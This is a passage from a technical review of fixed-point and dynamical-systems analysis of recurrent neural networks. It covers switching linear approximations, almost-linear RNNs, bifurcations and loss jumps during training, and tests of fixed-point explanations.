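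The method also works in systems without fixed points. One such test system had two stable loops, of radius 1 and 3, with an unstable loop of radius 2 between them, and ψ correctly placed the boundary at radius 2. No theorem connects the error in ψ to the error in the boundary's position, so simulated crossings are still needed as a check. *Generative Learning of Separatrices* (2026) instead trains a classifier to predict which attractor a state will reach and combines it with a generative model that produces points on the boundary. On three test systems, this approach came close to the accuracy of traditional methods.

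### Random chaotic networks

All these methods assume that a few fixed points or cycles organize the activity. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks*, examined a network where this is doubtful. It has N tanh units with random weights and, in some cases, a constant random input to each unit:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ) + ηᵢ

The weights Jᵢⱼ have mean 0 and variance g²/N. Without external input, a large network is chaotic if g exceeds 1. The number of fixed points then grows exponentially with N, and in a large network all of them are unstable, though each repels in only a small share of directions. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a related class of networks.

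The fixed points lie in a thin shell around the origin, and the activity lies in a larger one. The shells are thin because a state's squared distance from the origin is a sum over many nearly independent units. If the units' values were independent and Gaussian, this sum would typically vary by about 14% with 100 units and 1.4% with 10,000. As the number of units grows, the overlap between the shells vanishes, so a typical state is never at a fixed point, or even at the same distance from the origin as one.

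The fixed points still influence the activity. An earlier version of the work, *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022), compared the network's velocity with the velocity predicted by linearizing around the nearest fixed point. The correlation was about 0.5, so the linear prediction accounted for roughly a quarter of the variance. Moving the point of linearization straight toward or away from the origin reduced the accuracy only slightly, so most of the error came from the difference in direction between the state and the fixed point. Stubenrauch and colleagues describe the fixed points as landmarks that the activity passes and is partly attracted to. In the 2025 article, they also report that the fixed points and the activity vary mainly along the same directions.

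A large sample of fixed points can give a wrong impression of where a network spends its time, because the most common fixed points are not always the most informative. In another random model, *Non-reciprocal interactions and high-dimensional chaos* (2025) found that the chaotic activity had different properties from the most numerous fixed points.

These results do not carry over directly to trained networks. The theory assumes independent random weights, but training adds structure that the task requires. Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network, for instance, had random weights plus a low-rank addition, yet its state settled at attractors between pulses. The separate shells are more relevant to networks that remain chaotic while performing a task, and to parts of the state space that training has hardly affected.

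To test whether a local linear picture misleads for a particular trained network, an analyst can linearize around the fixed point nearest to each state visited on ordinary trials, then correlate the predicted velocity with the true one. A high correlation supports a local explanation for those states. If the correlation is closer to 0.5, the fixed points may still be landmarks, but their eigenvalues cannot account for most of the motion.

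## Can switching linear systems stand in for the network?

Linearizing around every fixed or slow point gives a collection of linear systems. A demanding test is to run this collection in place of the network. At each step, the analyst applies the linear system of the point nearest to the current state. The analyst then compares the resulting path with the network's.

Sussillo and Barak ran this test on their moving-average network, which stores the last two pulses as a position on a sheet of slow points. They used 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. Each time step of the replacement had four parts:

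1. Find the slow point nearest to the current state.
2. Compute the state's deviation δ from that point.
3. Compute the velocity Aδ + g, where A is the Jacobian of the velocity at the slow point and g is the small velocity that remains there.
4. Move the state by this velocity times the length of the step.

For each slow point, Sussillo and Barak chose a pulse of random size and let the full network respond to it for one second, because the pulse was too strong for the linear systems. They then ran the network and the linear systems from the same state for 20 seconds, decoded both stored pulses from the activity, and compared the two. The mean squared error was 0.074 for the older pulse and 0.0067 for the latest.

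These errors correspond to typical deviations of about 0.27 and 0.08, on pulses that range from −1 to 1. The replacement stores the new pulse fairly accurately, but it could turn an old value of 0.5 into 0.23 or 0.77. The original network's output had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷, so the linear systems transfer memories, but less precisely than the network does. The test does not cover the response to the pulse itself.

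The replacement is also much larger than the network, with 20 million numbers in its 2,000 Jacobians compared with 10,000 recurrent weights in the network. It helps an analyst only because the Jacobians are similar, each with two slow modes and 98 fast ones.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step adds an error ε along a mode with eigenvalue λ. The next step multiplies the existing error by λ and adds another ε, so after k steps the total is:

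ε(1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ)

The total error never exceeds 2ε for λ = 0.5, but reaches 63ε after 100 steps for λ = 0.99. A slow mode that preserves a memory also preserves errors, and the repelling direction of a saddle amplifies them. An error can also change which point is nearest, causing the switching system to apply the wrong linear system.

In the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), the linear rule near 0 doubles the state at each step, and the rule near the attractor at 0.957 removes 83% of the deviation from it. The table compares the network with two ways of applying these rules, all starting from 0.1. One feeds each prediction into the next step, and the other restarts from the network's true state at every step.

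| Step | Network | Free run | Restarted at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.395 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.751 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.931 | 0.904 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.953 | 0.940 |

The free run is least accurate at step 3, when the state is between the two fixed points. The attractor then removes the error, although an error along a line attractor would remain.

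Later studies therefore usually predicted only one step ahead, restarting from the true state each time. The 10% error that Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found in their sentiment networks comes from such predictions. When Smith and colleagues let linearized networks run freely for many steps, the paths diverged from the true ones. A one-step test measures how accurate the linear systems are near the network's usual path, but it cannot show whether they would produce that path by themselves.

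### Switching linear models

A switching linear model has several linear systems, called regimes, and uses one of them at each step. If z is the number of the current regime, the state follows:

h(t+1) = A_z h(t) + V_z u(t) + b_z + noise

Each regime has its own recurrent matrix A, input matrix V, constant b and noise level. In the basic version, the next regime depends only on the current one, through a fixed table of probabilities:

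P(z(t+1) = j | z(t) = i) = Pᵢⱼ

A switch can then happen anywhere in state space. This is a poor match for a trained network, whose local dynamics depend on where the state is. The recurrent version lets the state influence the choice:

P(z(t+1) = j | z(t) = i, h(t))

Each regime can then take over its own part of the state space, as each fixed point does in Sussillo and Barak's test.

The modeller has to choose the number of regimes, K, usually by fitting models with several values of K and comparing them. More regimes can follow a curved flow more closely, but they are harder to interpret and require more parameters. With 100 state variables and six inputs, each regime adds 10,700 parameters, not counting noise parameters.

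Fitting is also difficult because the regime at each step is not in the data and must be inferred. With three regimes and 25 steps, there are about 8.5 × 10¹¹ possible sequences. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) write in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that the complexity of this inference has largely limited switching models to low-dimensional systems with fairly simple dynamics.

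They also object that most of these models jump when the regime changes. The one-unit replacement does too, at the border between its two rules, which lies at 0.479, halfway between 0 and 0.957. The next state drops from 0.957 just below the border to 0.878 just above it. The real network changes smoothly there, and its next state is 0.743. Zhang and Saxena, in *Inference of Neural Dynamics Using Switching Recurrent Neural Networks*, switch between nonlinear networks instead of linear ones, because linear regimes may miss nonlinear dynamics.

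### The Jacobian switching model

Smith and colleagues developed a switching model that takes its linear systems from a recurrent network while that network is still training. The model has its own state, a, with as many entries as the network's state h. A second, smaller network called the expansion network, E, looks at a and proposes a nearby fixed point of the recurrent network. One step of the model works as follows:

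1. The expansion network proposes a point: e = E(a(t)).
2. The recurrent Jacobian J and the input Jacobian K of the recurrent network are computed at e, with the input held at u*.
3. The model updates its state: a(t+1) = e + J(a(t) − e) + K(u(t) − u*).

The matrices J and K are computed from the recurrent network's weights, so they add no parameters. The only additional parameters are those of the two-layer expansion network. For 100 state variables, it has about 20,000, fewer than an ordinary switching model would need for two regimes. This number stays the same however many points the expansion network proposes, so nobody has to choose how many points to use. The points can also vary continuously, which suits a line attractor.

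Training adjusts the recurrent network and the expansion network at the same time. It minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

| Term | What it penalizes | Typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| Network task loss | errors in the recurrent network's output | 1 |
| Model task loss | errors in the switching model's output | 1 |
| Fixed-point term, Σ\|e − F(e, u*)\|² | movement at the proposed points | 100 |
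| Approximation term, Σ\|a − h\|² | distance between the two states | 10 |

The fixed-point term is twice the speed function q, summed over the steps of a trial. It needs a large weight because the update in step 3 treats e as exactly fixed and leaves out any remaining motion. After training, the recurrent network and the switching model can each perform the task alone.

### Three tests

Smith and colleagues compared their method with ordinary linearization on two artificial tasks. They measured error as the distance between the true and approximated states, divided by the length of the true state and averaged over new trials. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this error over ten training runs.

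| Task | Network | Ordinary linearization, one step ahead | Switching model, whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit memory | GRU, 100 units | 0.290 ± 0.021 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
| Context-dependent integration | simple recurrent network, 128 units | 0.385 ± 0.038 | 0.0091 ± 0.0004 |

The switching model's error was 8 times smaller than the ordinary method's on the memory task and 42 times smaller on the integration task. Its test was also harder, because it ran freely for 25 steps while the ordinary method restarted from the true state at every step.

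These figures do not show how much of the gain comes from better linearization points, because the two methods were applied to different networks. Ordinary linearization used the nearest fixed point in an ordinarily trained network, while the switching model used learned points in a network that joint training had made easier to linearize. Applying the ordinary method to the jointly trained network would separate the two effects.

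The third test used recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements, over 2,296 trials of 900 milliseconds each. LFADS, a model that infers hidden dynamics from the spikes of single trials, uses a recurrent network to generate the activity. Smith and colleagues replaced that network with their pair of systems. On sample trials, the switching model closely followed the recurrent network.

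The expansion network could have set different dynamics at each step, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so a single linear system was enough. Its main rotation frequencies closely matched those from jPCA, a method that finds planes in which neural activity rotates.

### Joint training can change the network

The main objection to the method is that training adjusts the recurrent network's weights to reduce the linear model's errors as well as errors on the task, which can move the network toward a solution that is easy to linearize. Smith and colleagues describe this as a form of regularization, and their memory test shows how strong it can be.

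An ordinary GRU trained on the task had attractors for the eight memories and saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU had eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. A numerical search with a looser tolerance found more marginally stable points where the ordinary network had saddles. Different random starting weights gave the same result. Joint training that started from the weights of an ordinarily trained GRU did too, which shows that joint training can replace one mechanism with another.

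In the ordinary network, a pulse switches memories by pushing the state past a saddle, and the dynamics then carry it to another attractor. At a marginally stable point, a pulse instead moves the state along a mode with an eigenvalue near 1, and the state stays there. Smith and colleagues multiplied the left eigenvectors of the nine leading modes by the effect of each of the six possible pulses. At each memory, only the three pulses that would flip a bit had an appreciable effect, so a pulse that repeats a stored value leaves the memory unchanged.

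Marginal stability may be enough here because the memories need not last long. At every step, each input line is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1, so the chance of five zeros in a row on a line is 1 in 243. With an eigenvalue of 0.975, 88% of a deviation remains after five steps. The original flip-flop task had much longer gaps between pulses.

The other two tests gave a different result. On the integration task, a network trained in the ordinary way had essentially the same solution as the jointly trained one, although its eigenvalues tended to have larger imaginary parts. LFADS trained without the switching model also learned a single linear system. Joint training therefore does not always change the mechanism, but an analyst cannot know in advance whether it will.

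### Explaining an existing network

A jointly trained switching model explains the network it was trained with. It explains an ordinarily trained network only if the two have the same arrangement of fixed points, similar eigenvalues and similar selection vectors. Checking this requires the numerical search that joint training was meant to avoid. By this standard, the integration model explains the ordinarily trained network, but the memory model does not.

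To explain a particular network, the analyst can freeze its weights and train only the expansion network, using the fixed-point and approximation terms. The linear systems then describe the original network, and their error measures how well switching between them approximates it. A large error could also come from a poorly trained expansion network, so it helps to compare the points it proposes with those found by a direct search.

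If the aim is a network that people can understand, a change of mechanism is acceptable as long as the network still performs well. Smith and colleagues suggest that such networks might also be more robust, though testing this would require larger studies.

They also propose the method as a test of fixed-point analysis in general, because they expect the method to fail only when switching between linearizations describes the dynamics poorly. Success shows only that a network can solve the task this way, and an ordinarily trained network may solve it differently.

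### Almost-linear networks

Brenner and colleagues avoid the approximation altogether by using almost-linear networks, with only P rectified units:

h(t+1) = Sh(t) + WΦ(h(t)) + b

Φ rectifies only those P units. Each on/off pattern of these units defines a linear regime, so the network is a switching linear model with up to 2ᴾ regimes, and its state determines which regime applies.

All the regimes share one set of weights. When unit i switches on, the next state gains the i-th column of W times hᵢ. Since hᵢ is zero at the moment of switching, the update does not jump. Training is also simpler than in an ordinary switching model, because there is no hidden sequence of regimes to infer.

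Brenner and colleagues tested the design on two chaotic systems. One rectified unit, which gives two linear regions, was enough to reproduce the overall structure of the Rössler system. The Lorenz system required two units and three regions. Two of its regions contain unstable spirals, one for each lobe of the attractor, and the third contains a saddle that sends the state to one lobe or the other. These regions closely match those of the smallest piecewise-linear versions that mathematicians had built by hand. The pattern of transitions between regions was the same in all 20 training runs, whereas the regions of a standard piecewise-linear network varied strongly from run to run.

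The smallest networks reproduce the structure of these attractors but not their exact shape. A network with ten rectified units reproduced the shape of the Rössler attractor almost perfectly. It used only 45 of its 1,024 possible regions, and four of them contained 80% of the states. Brenner and colleagues suggest increasing P, the number of rectified units, until the fit stops improving.

An exact list of regimes does not directly show which attractor a given state will reach. An analyst still has to simulate the network or trace its basin boundaries, as Eisenmann and colleagues do.

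Almost-linear networks can also perform tasks. Brenner and Koppe (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, added an input term, Cu(t), and trained such networks on text, images, speech and memory tasks. Because the input enters separately, the recurrent Jacobian depends only on which units are on. An analyst can therefore compute a region's Jacobian without choosing an input, but still has to choose a constant input to locate the fixed points.

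When classifying film reviews, digits and spoken commands, the networks mainly added up evidence linearly. On most single tasks, networks with few rectified units matched or outperformed fully nonlinear ones. *Efficient “horizon widening” for chatbots* (2026), the Ernst Strüngmann Institute's summary of this work, describes a common pattern in which slow linear dynamics hold the memory and the rectified units switch between ways of processing it.

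An almost-linear network, like a jointly trained one, is a more readable alternative to an existing GRU or tanh network. It does not explain the existing network, because it may solve the task differently.

### Reducing a larger network

Small almost-linear networks can be hard to train even when they have enough regions for the task. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) therefore train a network with ten rectified units and then simplify it. Their method relies on a lower limit on the number of units. Each linear region normally contains at most one fixed point, so a network with Q fixed points needs at least Q regions and therefore at least log₂Q rectified units.

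Making a rectified unit linear merges the regions on either side of its threshold. Tamura and Tanaka try different sets of units and reject any set that would merge two visited regions with different fixed points. They then retrain the network while gradually making the chosen units linear:

φ(x) = (1 − α)max(0, x) + αx

The value of α rises from 0 to 1 over 200 training steps or epochs, and the larger network serves as a teacher. The table gives the success rates for reaching a minimal model from 30 random starts per condition. The Chua and Dadras systems are chaotic.

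| Task | Fixed points | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit memory | 9 | 48% | 92% |
| 3-bit memory | 27 | 29% | 78% |
| Chua system, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua system, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua system, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras system | 5 | 0% | 15% |

For the memory tasks, the fixed points are counted on an ideal grid in which each bit has two attractors and a saddle between them, so three bits give 3³ = 27 points. One bit needs three regions and therefore two rectified units, which fits the six units that Tamura and Tanaka used for three bits.

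The successful memory networks had all their attractors in the right places, but many saddles were missing or misplaced. With three bits, the reduced networks had 41% of the grid's saddles, compared with 28% in the larger networks they came from and 24% in small networks trained directly. The reduced networks generally had higher task errors than the larger ones. Retraining changed the fixed points as well as the number of regions, so a reduced network is not simply a summary of the larger one.

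## How do fixed points appear and change during training?

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, and the fixed points usually move only slightly with each step. But at some weights, a tiny change makes fixed points appear, vanish or change stability, which is called a bifurcation. Eisenmann and colleagues recount that Doya pointed out in 1992 that training can cause bifurcations even in a network with a single unit, and that the loss can jump when they occur.

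Training often has to cross a bifurcation, for example when a network learns a memory task. A tanh network with small enough weights has one fixed point, and every state converges to it. A network that stores a bit in attractors needs at least two of them, so training that starts from small weights can reach this solution only through a bifurcation.

### Bifurcations in a one-unit network

Suppose training adjusts the self-weight w and the bias b of a single unit:

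h(t+1) = tanh(wh(t) + b)

In a saddle-node bifurcation, an attractor and a repelling point merge and vanish, or appear together. With w = 2, this happens at a bias of about 0.533, just as it did for a constant input of that size. A state that starts at −1 settles near −0.74 when b = 0.53, but near 0.99 when b = 0.54.

Now suppose the target for the final state is 0. Raising the bias reduces the squared error to about 0.5, when the attractor reaches −0.707. Then the attractor vanishes and the error jumps to 0.97. No bias makes the state settle at the target, because with w = 2 the unit has no attractor between −0.707 and 0.707. Doya had warned of such cases, in which the behaviour changes discretely and the target may be unreachable.

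In a pitchfork bifurcation, one fixed point splits into three. With b = 0 and w below 1, the only fixed point is an attractor at 0. When w passes 1, this point starts to repel and an attractor appears on each side of it. The new attractors are at ±0.17 for w = 1.01 and ±0.50 for w = 1.1. They move apart continuously as w grows, so the loss doesn't have to jump.

The pitchfork depends on the symmetry between positive and negative states. With b = 0.1, the original attractor moves upward without splitting as w grows, and a separate pair of fixed points appears near −0.48 in a saddle-node bifurcation when w reaches about 1.30. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* describes a network in which a pitchfork and then a cascade of saddle-node bifurcations create new attractors during learning, some of which encode false memories. Old memories disappear abruptly through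 the same mechanism.

A cycle can also form around a fixed point that loses stability. When w falls below −1, the point at 0 starts to repel and the state alternates between two values (±0.50 for w = −1.1). This is a flip bifurcation. With two or more units, a pair of complex eigenvalues can cross the stability boundary, and the state then circles the fixed point. In the simplest case, the radius ρ follows dρ/dt = μρ − ρ³. It shrinks to zero when μ is negative and settles at √μ when μ is positive, so the loop starts small. This is called a Hopf bifurcation in continuous time and a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation in discrete time.

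### Why gradients explode or vanish

Eisenmann and colleagues proved two theorems about what bifurcations do to the loss gradient in piecewise-linear networks. Both concern the way a weight affects the state over many steps. Let s be the derivative of the state with respect to one weight. At each step, the recurrent Jacobian J carries the earlier effect forward, and the weight adds a direct effect p:

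s(t+1) = Js(t) + p

Near an attracting fixed point, s settles at (I − J)⁻¹p. The gradient explodes if the inverse grows without bound, and it vanishes if p goes to zero.

The first theorem covers the degenerate transcritical bifurcation, in which an eigenvalue approaches 1 while the fixed point moves off to infinity. A unit that is on and follows h(t+1) = ah(t) + 1 has its fixed point at 1/(1 − a), and the derivative of that position with respect to a is 1/(1 − a)²:

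| a | Fixed point | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

At a = 1 the fixed point no longer exists and the state grows forever. The theorem applies to every starting state in the basin of attraction, and to cycles as well as fixed points. Its proof relies on running each path until it converges, so the gradient is infinite for infinitely long runs. In a run of 100 steps from h = 0, the derivative at a = 1 is 4,950, which is still large enough to change the weights drastically in one training step.

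The second theorem covers the border-collision bifurcation, in which a fixed point or a point of a cycle reaches the border where a unit switches on or off. Take this network:

h(t+1) = ½h(t) − 2 max(h(t), 0) + b

For negative b, the map has an attracting fixed point at 2b. As b rises to 0, this point reaches the border. For positive b, the fixed point lies at 0.4b and repels, and a two-step cycle attracts the state instead. The direct effect p of a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit the weight comes from. That activity is zero at the border, so the derivative with respect to the weight ½ shrinks to zero there.

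Eisenmann and colleagues state this theorem for all parameters, but their proof covers only the outgoing weights of the unit at the border. In the example, the derivative with respect to b stays at 2 up to the border. The gradient for part of the network can therefore vanish while the rest still learns. A corollary extends the result to a type of flip bifurcation in these networks, because a two-step cycle collides with a border when the bifurcation occurs.

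Whether the loss jumps when the gradient vanishes depends on the dynamics on the other side of the border. If an attractor becomes unstable as it crosses the border, gradients can explode immediately afterwards, which makes the loss very steep there.

### Loss cliffs and bifurcation curves

Eisenmann and colleagues compared the loss with the bifurcations directly by training a network to reproduce a 16-step cycle. They let training change only two parameters, so they could plot the loss over a plane. They used SCYFI to find the fixed points and cycles on a grid of parameter values, and marked a bifurcation wherever a fixed point or cycle appeared, vanished or changed stability between neighbouring grid points. The bifurcations formed curves that closely followed the cliffs in the loss. In two training runs from different starting values, the loss jumped as soon as the parameters crossed one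 of these curves.

They found the same association in a network with 272 parameters that they trained on the membrane voltage of a cortical neuron. The loss had several steep jumps. The network produced realistic spikes just before one of them, but a degenerate transcritical bifurcation then sent its state toward minus infinity, and it lost the learned behaviour. In another network, trained on a simulated neuron, a jump coincided with a border collision that turned a fixed point into a cycle.

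These examples show that a jump in the loss can mark the moment when a mechanism appears or breaks down, so it is worth checking for changes in the fixed points around a jump. Because they are only examples, they do not show what share of loss jumps in ordinary training come from bifurcations.

### Generalized teacher forcing

Generalized teacher forcing is a training method that keeps the network close to the data. At each step, it replaces the network's state h with a mixture:

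(1 − α)h + αh̄

Here h̄ is a state computed from the data, and α is between 0 and 1. Only a share 1 − α of the network's own state passes to the next step, so every Jacobian in the gradient is multiplied by 1 − α. The norm of a matrix measures how much it can stretch a vector. If the norms of S and W add up to r, the product of n Jacobians has a norm of at most [(1 − α)r]ⁿ. When α exceeds 1 − 1/r, this bound is below 1, so no eigenvalue of the product can equal 1, as a degenerate transcritical bifurcation would require. For r = 1.25, α has to exceed 0.2. If r is at most 1, any α between 0 and 1 is enough.

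Eisenmann and colleagues trained a ten-unit network on a simple cycle with and without this method. Without it, the loss had several sharp jumps, even though they limited the size of the gradient. With α = 0.1, the loss fell smoothly.

The proof does not rule out border collisions, and it applies only while data correct the network's state. Once the network runs freely, its Jacobian is J rather than (1 − α)J, so the fixed points an analyst later examines may still have gone through bifurcations during training. The method also needs data from which to compute h̄, which are available when fitting a model to recordings but often not when training a network on a task.

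In a small test on neural recordings, Eisenmann and colleagues checked whether a training step ten times the usual size would take the network out of a regime with a stable fixed point, and took the larger step if it would. Training was faster on average over six runs.

### Bifurcations without jumps

Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*, also followed attractors during training, but saw no connection between bifurcations and jumps in performance. They trained three kinds of network on Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave task. In an ordinary LSTM, a stable fixed point became unstable during training and a cycle replaced it as the attractor. This change was impossible in a second LSTM, whose weights they restricted so that all states converge to one fixed point. Its mean squared error was 0.49, about what a constant output of zero would give, compared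 with 0.0048 for the ordinary LSTM.

The third network had an orthogonal weight matrix, whose eigenvalues all have magnitude 1. It learned the task with an error of 0.0041 without going through this bifurcation. In another task, the networks had to report the order of two symbols hidden in a long sequence. The LSTM gained fixed points during training, while the orthogonal network started with a cloud of fixed points and training only moved them. With sequences of 300 symbols, the orthogonal network reached 99.5% accuracy and the LSTM stayed at chance. Networks can therefore acquire a memory with or without a bifurcation.

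These results are compatible with the theorems, which concern particular bifurcations in piecewise-linear networks. A cycle that grows from a fixed point starts small, so the output can change gradually. A bifurcation can also hardly affect the task. In the symbol task, for example, the LSTM developed a cycle under a constant input that represented an irrelevant symbol. The loss is most likely to jump when an attractor that the task relies on vanishes or moves abruptly.

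Ribeiro and colleagues explain the difficulty of training differently. If the network's state update can push nearby states apart, the steepness and curvature of the loss can grow exponentially with sequence length. In a two-unit LSTM with chaotic dynamics, the loss was full of local minima over a range of weights, not just at isolated cliffs.

Some networks are chaotic before training and stop being chaotic as they learn. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vaidya, 2026) analyzes a large random network that receives its own output as feedback. Training changes only the output weights, and the target is a constant. As the output grows toward the target, the feedback suppresses the network's fluctuations until they stop at a bifurcation. For random weights of strength g = 1.3, this happens when the output divided by the square root of the number of units reaches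 0.2. The learning rate affects when the network reaches this critical output but not its value.

### Abrupt learning without a bifurcation

A sudden drop in the loss does not have to come from a bifurcation either. Dinc and colleagues studied a task in which the output must stay at 0 until time T and then be 1 until time 2T. A ghost can provide the delay, because a state that starts at κ = 0 in its standard equation, dκ/dt = r + κ², escapes after a time π/(2√r). The delay is therefore right when:

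r* = π²/(4T²)

Dinc and colleagues trained r alone. They let the output switch from 0 to 1 when the state escapes, and used the total time with a wrong output as the loss:

| Value of r | Output switches on | Loss | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| above r* | too early | T − π/(2√r) | lowers r |
| between r*/4 and r* | too late | π/(2√r) − T | raises r |
| below r*/4 | not before the trial ends | T | none |

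The loss is nearly flat when r is large and gets steeper as r falls. With T = 100, a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and a start at 10r*, training took about 1,500 steps. The gradient formula implies that the loss falls from 0.29T to zero in the last 23. This drop is abrupt because the delay is very sensitive to r when r is small. No fixed point appears or vanishes during training, because r stays positive throughout.

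The same sensitivity makes training unstable. At r*, the slope of the loss is 2T³/π² on one side and minus that on the other, so r jumps back and forth across the best value. If one step carries it from r* to r*/4, the output no longer switches on during the trial. Small changes in r then have no effect on the loss, and learning stops. Setting the size of the step equal to the distance of ¾r* gives the critical learning rate:

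α* = 3π⁴/(32T⁵)

For T = 100 this is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matched the simulations. Doubling the delay lowers it by a factor of 32, or 16 if the loss is the average error per unit of time instead of the total. The zone without a gradient begins at r*/4, where r is still positive, so training can fail before it reaches the bifurcation at r = 0.

### Ghosts in larger networks

Dinc and colleagues then trained 100-unit networks on the same task, starting with rank-1 weight matrices, which reduce the network's dynamics to a single variable. A ghost formed as the loss dropped, and the reduced system had exactly one fixed point after every training step in the range they examined. Unlike the one-parameter model, this network eventually stopped oscillating around the solution, because training also increased the curvature at the ghost. At a higher learning rate, a saddle-node bifurcation occurred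 and the gradient fell almost to zero.

Training on harder tasks produced both bifurcations and ghosts. A rank-2 network had to remember which of two cues it had received and respond after a delay, and its loss dropped twice during training. At the first drop, a bifurcation created two attractors, one for each response, so the network distinguished the cues but responded too early. At the second drop, two ghosts formed and delayed the responses. A full-rank network trained on this task also developed new fixed points first and a ghost later.

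Full-rank networks also had a critical learning rate, but for the simple delay task it was nearly 100 times that of rank-1 networks. In one full-rank network that had stopped learning, the gradient vanished because the network gave a confident wrong answer that small weight changes could not alter. Vanishing gradients usually come from units near the flat ends of tanh, but most of this network's units were not there.

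This explanation suggests two remedies. One is to let training change more ranks of the weight matrix. Higher-rank networks learned sooner and got stuck less often, although part of the benefit may come from different starting weights. The other is to make the output less confident by having it change more gradually between 0 and 1, so that small changes in the state still affect the loss. Of 100 rank-1 networks trained at a high learning rate, 48 got stuck, and lowering their output confidence let them recover. Lowering confidence also improved accuracy in full-rank networks, but lowering it too far prevented lasting learning.

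Earlier, Nakahara and Doya (1998), in *Near Saddle-Node Bifurcation Behavior as Dynamics in Working Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior*, used simulated evolution to optimize networks for a working-memory task and also found behaviour near a saddle-node bifurcation. Since they used no gradient, the task itself probably favours this solution.

### When training chooses a cycle instead

A network can also time its response with a limit cycle. Kurtkaya and colleagues trained more than 35,000 networks to find out when each mechanism develops. In the main task, a network received one of two cues, waited and then responded. In some versions, it also had to return its output to zero afterward.

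Slow points were common with short delays and low learning rates. Longer delays and higher learning rates favoured limit cycles, and still higher rates prevented learning. When networks had to be silent after responding, almost all the successful ones used limit cycles. A cycle can easily meet this requirement because its motion carries the output back to zero.

Two small models help explain the effect of the delay. For slow points, the highest usable learning rate is inversely proportional to the delay raised to a power between 4 and 5, depending on the lengths of the delay and the response. For a cycle whose only trainable parameter is its frequency, the power is between 2 and 3. Doubling the delay lowers the limit by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points and 4 to 8 for cycles. In the trained networks, the power was about 2.40 without the silent period and 1.57 with it. The second value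 is below the range predicted for cycles, which is not surprising because the networks have thousands of weights and the cycle model has one trainable parameter.

The mechanism can also change within a single training run. In a rank-2 network with a delay of 150 milliseconds, a line of slow points formed after the first drop in the loss. With further training, the line bent into a curve, and eventually a limit cycle replaced it. The network could delay its response both early in training and at the end, but an analysis would have found a different mechanism each time. A study that compares a network with an animal should therefore report the learning rate, the length of training and what the task requires after the response.

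### Following fixed points across checkpoints

To see how a mechanism develops, an analyst can save the weights at regular checkpoints, with more of them around sudden changes in the loss, and compare the fixed points. The procedure has four steps:

1. At each checkpoint, search from states that the network visits with its current weights, and also from the fixed points of the previous checkpoint.
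2. Predict where each old fixed point should have moved.
3. Match it to a new point close to the prediction, and compare their eigenvalues.
4. If no match exists, search at weights between the two checkpoints.

For the prediction, apply the new update function once to the old fixed point h*. The resulting displacement gives the expected movement:

change in h* ≈ (I − J)⁻¹(F_new(h*) − h*)

Matching each point to its nearest neighbour without this check can hide a bifurcation. In the one-unit network with w = 2, suppose the bias is 0.53 at one checkpoint and 0.54 at the next. By the second checkpoint, the lower attractor at −0.74 has vanished along with the memory it held, and the only remaining fixed point is the other memory, at 0.99. A program that pairs every old point with the nearest new one would record a movement of 1.73. The formula gives a movement of about 0.05, so the match is wrong.

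The opposite error is to report a bifurcation when the search merely missed a point. Dinc and colleagues found a slow point midway through training on one task but not later. It may have vanished, or the later searches may have missed it. In a tanh network away from a bifurcation, the Poincaré–Hopf rule requires an odd number of fixed points, so an even count can reveal that the search missed some. This check does not work for piecewise-linear networks with unbounded activity, where a single fixed point can disappear to infinity.

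Eisenmann and colleagues plot the position of every fixed point and cycle along one principal component of the activity against the training step. Sudden changes are easy to see in this plot, but two points that are far apart in other dimensions can overlap, so points and cycles should be matched across checkpoints using the full state. A straight line between the weights at two checkpoints is not the path that training took, so a bifurcation on that line does not identify the training step at which the change occurred.

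## How can a fixed-point explanation be tested?

A fixed-point explanation of a trained network involves three claims: the points exist, they govern the network's activity, and the task depends on them. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. For example, Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained a network to add up one of two noisy signals and found unstable fixed points in it. However, the network did not use these points to store the total, at least not directly, and its activity oscillated instead.

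| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The points exist | they remain, with the same eigenvalues, when a stricter search starts from other states |
| They govern the activity | the linearization predicts how the state responds to a new push |
| The task depends on them | disrupting them impairs the task as predicted, and an equally large disruption elsewhere does not |

For slow points, the existence claim is that the speed is low enough for the length of the task. Testing the other two claims requires an intervention. An analyst can set every unit of an artificial network to any value, which experimenters cannot do in a living brain.

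### Pushing the state

Near a fixed point, a small push along a right eigenvector changes by a factor of λ at each step. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues therefore give different predictions. The table follows a push of 0.01 in discrete time:

| Direction | λ | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 | the state returns and the output recovers |
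| Slow | 0.99 | 0.0090 | 0.0082 | the stored value stays shifted |
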